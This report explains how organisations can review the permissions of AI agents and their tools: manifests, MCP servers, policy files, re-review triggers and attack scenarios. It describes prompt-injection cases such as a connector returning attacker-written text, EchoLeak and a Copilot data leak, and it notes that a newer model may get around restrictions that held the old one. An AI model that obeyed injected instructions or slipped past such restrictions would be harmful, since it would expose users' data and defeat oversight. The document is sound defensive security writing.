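The findings are useful as a checklist, but they don't show how common the failures are, because they describe agents that NVIDIA managed to exploit. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it assessed, how many had each failure or how often two testers would have agreed. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells and distributes products for isolating agents. The four failures are still plausible, because each gives an attacker access that has proved harmful in earlier incidents.

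### Manifests for tools

Many of an agent's permissions come from third-party tools. Most organisations will want to review something shorter than the code of every MCP server. They could check a permission manifest, a file in which the developer states the access a tool needs, such as one folder and one web service. Phone apps have long had these manifests, and AgentBound, a research system, applies the idea to MCP servers.

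A manifest can omit a permission the tool needs or include one it doesn't need. Users notice only the omissions, so a reviewer should spend more time on entries that look unnecessary than on missing ones. A program that generates manifests from code needs separate error rates for omitted and unnecessary permissions, because an overall accuracy figure counts a nuisance and a security hole equally.

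Counting the operations in a server's code can show that the server is able to open files, but a reviewer also needs to know who chooses the file. A server that opens only its own settings gets the same count as one that opens whatever path the model supplies.

A manifest limits access only when software enforces it. For rendering in MCP Apps, the chat application turns a page's declared domains into rules for the browser. For a local MCP server, the operating system would have to enforce the declared limits on files and connections. A server that runs outside the sandbox with all of the user's rights can exceed the permissions in its manifest.

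### Reviewing a tool and reviewing its data

Anthropic distinguishes two risks in anything an agent connects to. The first is that the tool contains harmful code, which an organisation addresses by reading the source, checking the publisher's signature and pinning the version. The second is that the tool's code is harmless but the text it returns contains an injected instruction. For example, a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still return a project description written by an attacker.

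A reviewer can approve a tool once for each version, but its data may change with every call, so the review should record who can write to each data source. The company's own price list may be editable by only two employees, while anyone can write to an inbox or a public code project. Who can write to a source determines how much the assistant's other permissions should allow while text from that source is in the model's input.

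Anthropic recommends inspecting results from network tools before they reach the model, as thoroughly as web pages. A small, fast model can do the inspection. Inspection adds a delay and misses some attacks, but checking the logs afterwards is unlikely to reveal an attack.

Remote tools are harder to review than local ones. An organisation can install version 2.1 of a local tool and keep it indefinitely. A hosted MCP server runs on its operator's machines, and the operator can replace the code at any time without changing anything the customer has installed.

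A server sends the model a description of each tool, so the harness could detect some of these changes by storing a fingerprint of every description and stopping if one changes. This check would miss a server that leaves its descriptions unchanged but starts copying the data it receives.

Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises treating all others as untrusted. It suggests first testing these on invented data, in an environment where a malicious tool can do little harm. Testing finds tools that misbehave from the start, but the organisation also needs limits that still hold if a tool starts misbehaving later, such as a read-only access token. Anthropic notes that an organisation can give far more people an agent with read-only access to a database than one that can change live records.

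### Checking policy files like code

An organisation that keeps its permissions in a file can manage that file like source code. NVIDIA suggests this for OpenShell policies, which teams can keep under version control and audit. For each proposed change, a second person compares the old and new versions, and software runs the tests from the record before the change takes effect. The version history shows who widened a permission and when.

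A short change can grant a lot of access, as a single line for `github.com` does. The record helps because the reviewer must write a new blast radius beside the new line. A program could also compare the old and new versions of the policy, as Progent's solver does for tool calls, so that people need only read the changes that widen it.

The file may not contain the whole policy. Codex profiles inherit rules and Claude Code merges lists, so the reviewer has to examine the combined result. The stored file may also omit permissions granted during a run, such as an OpenShell operator's approval of a server, so an organisation that relies on the file needs to collect those approvals too.

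If the agent works in the same code repository as the policy file, the repository should require a person to approve any change to the policy, and the automated tests should run from a copy the agent can't edit.

### Changes that reopen a review

When a permission is widened, reviewers should reopen both its row and the combined row. If they reopen only the first, they could miss new risks from permissions used together. The Cloud Security Alliance asks organisations to score a vendor again at renewal and after material changes, because autonomy and integrations tend to grow.

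In OpenShell, operators must create a new sandbox to widen file or process rules, which gives a reviewer a natural time to check the change. They can widen network rules and credentials without restarting anything, so those changes can more easily go unreviewed.

Some changes matter although the list of permissions stays the same:

- *A component moves.* When Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine, a server with the same tools could suddenly reach much more.
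- *The data changes.* The analyst may save a customer list in the folder of ordinary notes. The permission to read that folder then exposes more than it did on the day of the review.
- *More people can use the agent.* A private assistant that joins a shared chat channel can disclose everything it reads to the channel's members.
- *The model changes.* A more capable model may find a way around a restriction that stopped the old one, so the boundary tests should run again.

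Reviewers can also revisit a refusal. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released. It expects to release models of similar ability more widely once safeguards improve and the operators of important systems have made those systems stronger. Recording the reason for a refusal makes it easier to tell when that reason no longer applies.

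Repeating the whole review after every change would exhaust the reviewers, and they would start approving records unread. The analyst's company could run the tests automatically after each change, have a person check only widened permissions and failed tests, and repeat the whole review once a year.

### Permissions or attack scenarios

Many security teams review a system by imagining attacks on it or tracing how data moves through it. Both methods follow a path from beginning to end, whereas a permission record divides the system into parts. TechRepublic gives an example of an attack path from OWASP's list, in which an attacker hijacks an agent's goal, the agent misuses a tool, the failure spreads to other systems, and people trust the result too much.

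Khoo and colleagues prefer to organise reviews by capability, for practical reasons. Reviewing tool by tool produces too many rules, because dozens of search tools do much the same thing while a single GitHub server does many different things. Most people can also understand what it means for an agent to run code. Developers can declare capabilities on a simple form for a central team to check, whereas those without security training find it difficult to construct attack scenarios.

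Forms are also easier to compare, because two reviewers who list an application's folders and servers should arrive at nearly the same list. If they imagine attacks instead, their lists may differ more, and neither reviewer can tell how many attacks both have missed.

The main objection is that each part of a system can look safe on a list even if the parts are unsafe in combination. In the earlier build server example, each row of the coding assistant's record would have looked modest. Khoo and colleagues concede this, listing risks from interacting capabilities among those that may remain after an organisation has applied its controls.

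Christodorescu and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. They examined 11 real attacks on agents and named the security principles that each one violated. A permission list deals well with least privilege, but their principles also include secure information flow, which means that data goes only where it should. They classify a Microsoft Copilot data leak as a violation of both principles and of the rule that software must check every access. The cases are published attacks chosen to illustrate different problems, so they can't show how often attacks violate each principle.

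The combined row addresses this objection. Examining every combination separately would be impossible with many tools, since even ten tools have 1,013 combinations of two or more. Instead, the reviewer covers them together with the procedure for finding effective permission, and the tests then check whether the most important paths are closed.

This reply is good but incomplete, because the procedure finds only paths that its rules describe, and tests cover only attempts that somebody thought of. In EchoLeak, a reviewer would have needed to know that an approved Microsoft address could fetch other addresses on request. Attack scenarios help to find such facts because the person inventing them is looking for a way around the permissions.

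It makes sense to complete a permission record for every application, but to do scenario work only for those with a serious combined row. The report assistant probably doesn't need scenario work. An agent that reads a company's email, changes its customer database and writes to outsiders should have both.

### Whether reviews reduce incidents

No study appears to have shown that these reviews reduce incidents. Khoo and colleagues state that ARC has not been empirically evaluated, and their comparison with three other approaches lists no empirical evaluations of those either. The worked examples show that a team can complete the process, but a review that is easy to complete may still miss important risks.

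A direct test of whether reviews reduce incidents would need many applications. If 5 per cent of unreviewed assistants had a serious incident each year and a review halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 assistants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. These incident rates are invented, but few organisations run that many comparable assistants, and fewer would leave half of them unreviewed. Reviewed applications may also report more incidents, because the review gives each risk an owner watching for it.

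Researchers could run smaller experiments in which reviewers examine applications with known faults, such as access to an unnecessary folder, an unenforced rule or a hidden path between two tools. Some reviewers would use a permission record, some would construct attack scenarios, and some would do both. The researchers would count the faults each group found, the harmless permissions it refused and the hours it took.
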